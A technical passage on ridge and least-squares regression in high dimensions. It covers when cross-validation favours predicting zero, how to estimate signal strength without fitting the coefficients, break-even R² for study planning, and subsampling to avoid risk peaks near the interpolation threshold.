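An infinite penalty gives the null estimator and is best when every true slope is zero, so if cross-validation error is lowest at the largest penalty tried, that is some evidence for predicting zero. That penalty must be large enough to make the fit nearly zero, which for isotropic features means that nλ is far above (√n + √p)². Otherwise, the range of penalties may just be too short. Including the null estimator as a candidate avoids this problem.

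How strong is this evidence? When λ is very large, the ridge coefficients are close to Xᵀy/(nλ). Substituting this into the leave-one-out error shows that a large finite penalty has a lower error than predicting zero exactly when

Σ yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) > 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different observations. With no signal the sum has mean zero, so it is positive about half the time, and cross-validation then chooses a finite penalty even though there is nothing to learn. A single choice of the largest penalty is therefore weak evidence when the alternative is a very weak signal. In the stock-return study by Guo and colleagues, where each choice rested on one validation month, it was weaker still.

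### Estimating the signal without the coefficients

The same sum, divided by n(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of r² for isotropic features. Each vector yᵢxᵢ has mean β, and because observations are independent, the inner product of two such vectors has mean β·β = r². Each vector is a very noisy estimate of β, but averaging over n(n − 1)/2 pairs reduces the noise. Subtracting the result from the sample variance of the responses gives an estimate of σ². Neither step requires a good estimate of β or assumes that most coefficients are zero.

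Livne (2022), in *A zero-estimator approach for estimating the signal level in a high-dimensional regression*, calls this the naive estimator and shows that, for Gaussian data, it is asymptotically equivalent to one that Dicker proposed in 2014. Its variance is about

(2/n)[(1 + p/n)(r² + σ²)² − σ⁴ + 3r⁴].

Suppose there are 1,000 observations and 2,000 coefficients, the response variance is known to be 1, and the estimated R² is 20%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Minimum-norm least squares would need an R² above 67% to beat zero at this δ. The estimate is imprecise, but it is far enough below 67% to rule that out.

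Cases near the break-even point are harder to judge. With 1,000 observations, 100 coefficients and an estimated R² of 10%, the standard error is 2.5 points, so n × R², which has to exceed p = 100, could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 150. Ridge regression tolerates more error, because to beat zero its penalty only needs an SNR estimate that is positive and at most twice the true value.

According to the variance formula, with 1,000 observations and 1,000 coefficients, the estimate of r² is negative in about half of data sets with no signal, a third of those with an R² of 2%, and 2% of those with an R² of 10%. So if cross-validation chooses the null estimator by selecting the largest penalty in the range, an R² of 10% is unlikely, but an R² of 2% is still plausible.

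Livne reduces the variance with "zero-estimators", statistics whose mean is known to be zero. With one standard Gaussian feature, the average of xᵢ² − 1 is a zero-estimator. When it is positive, the inputs are larger than usual and the naive estimate tends to be too high, so subtracting a multiple of it reduces the variance. In the example with n = p and r² = σ² = 1, the best combination of zero-estimators lowers the variance from 20/n to 12/n.

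But that combination depends on the unknown β. Estimating all p² of its weights adds 32/n to the variance in the same example, more than doubling its original value. Livne therefore uses either a single zero-estimator or those for a few selected features, and reports improvements on four real data sets. The gain is small for weak signals, because zero-estimators of this kind can remove at most 8r⁴/n, which is about 1% of the variance when n = p = 1,000 and R² is 5%.

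The method also requires knowing the distribution of the features or having many extra observations of them without responses. Correlated features must first be transformed to isotropic ones, and when p exceeds n, the labelled data alone are not enough to estimate the covariance matrix needed for this. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference for Multivariate High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2025) extends the moment approach to several responses at once, again without fitting all the coefficients.

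### Planning a study before seeing the responses

An analyst can ask in advance how large R² would have to be. *Designing for Prediction*, from October 2026, gives the expected leave-one-out R² of least squares with an intercept as approximately (nψ − 1)/(n − 1), where

ψ = R² − (1 − R²)(p + 1)/((n − p − 1)D*).

D* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly the observations share leverage. An observation's leverage is the weight of its own response in its fitted value, which is Sᵢᵢ at zero penalty. If all leverages are equal, D* is 1 and the break-even R² is about (p + 2)/n, close to the p/n in the rule n × R² > p. A few observations with extreme feature values lower D* and raise the break-even R².

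The paper tests the formulas in 1,920 simulated settings, with about 1,000 data sets each. The settings vary in sample size (30 to 600), coefficients per observation (0.1 to 2, counting the intercept), R² (10% to 90%), and patterns of correlation, leverage and sparsity. With at most half a coefficient per observation, the median absolute error of the least-squares formula falls from 0.029 at n = 30 to 0.001 at n = 600. The median error is larger near the interpolation threshold, at 0.056 with 0.9 coefficients per observation.

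A similar formula for ridge replaces p with a smaller effective number of coefficients and also works when p exceeds n. It is too optimistic by about 0.04 when features are correlated and the coefficients put less weight on the high-variance directions. An error that large could hide ridge's entire gain from a weak signal, and the simulations include no cases with an R² below 10%.

Uneven leverage hurts least squares in a smartphone dataset, where the task is to predict how sociable 620 people are from 100 measures of phone use, many of them highly skewed. D* is 0.35, so least squares needs an R² of 36% to beat the mean. The estimated R² is 13%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 20%, and the realised leave-one-out R² is −17%. Transforming each feature to a roughly Gaussian shape raises D* to 0.96 and lowers the required R² to 17%. The estimated R² is then also 17%, and least squares predicts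 0.4% better than the mean. Ridge explains 8% of the variance with the original features and 12% with the transformed ones. The agreement between predicted and realised values is not independent evidence for the formulas, because both are calculated from the same residuals.

The paper also reports a break-even R² of 2.5% for ridge with the original 100 features, although ridge with the best penalty should never predict worse than the null estimator. The discrepancy comes from the benchmark, which is the mean of all 620 responses, including the one being predicted. Predicting each response by the mean of the other 619 would give an R² of about −2/620, or −0.3%.

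The break-even condition is a minimum for a planned study, because if the study just meets it, the model will predict better than the mean in about half of samples.

### Adding the null estimator to the candidates

*Mitigating multiple descents* (Patil, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2022) turns these checks into a procedure that removes the peak from almost any prediction method. The procedure sets aside a small validation set, fits the method to random subsamples of many sizes, and keeps the size with the lowest validation error. If a method has lower validation error with 500 observations than with 900, the procedure uses 500.

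They prove that the limiting risk is at most the original method's lowest limiting risk over all sample sizes up to n. The proof requires only that the method's risk converges to a well-behaved limit, so the model need not be linear. If the analyst includes the null estimator among the candidates, the limiting risk is also at most the null risk.

For minimum-norm least squares with 1,000 isotropic features and an SNR of 4, the risk bound falls as the number of observations grows to 500, stays flat until about 1,333, and then falls again. At an SNR of 1, the bound stays at the null risk until there are 2,000 observations.

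In simulations at both SNRs, with 100 of the 1,000 observations held out for validation, the risk no longer peaked. Averaging the fits from several subsamples of the same size lowered the risk further, especially near n = p. The paper's theory does not explain this improvement. The procedure sometimes did slightly worse than the original method because it trained on only 900 observations.

Validation can still select the wrong candidate when the signal is weak. If a well-shrunk model truly explains 1% of the variance, its estimated R² on 100 validation cases has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the null estimator has the lower validation error about 30% of the time. Choosing the null estimator in that case gives up only the 1%, whereas an unshrunk fit near n = p can have many times the null risk.
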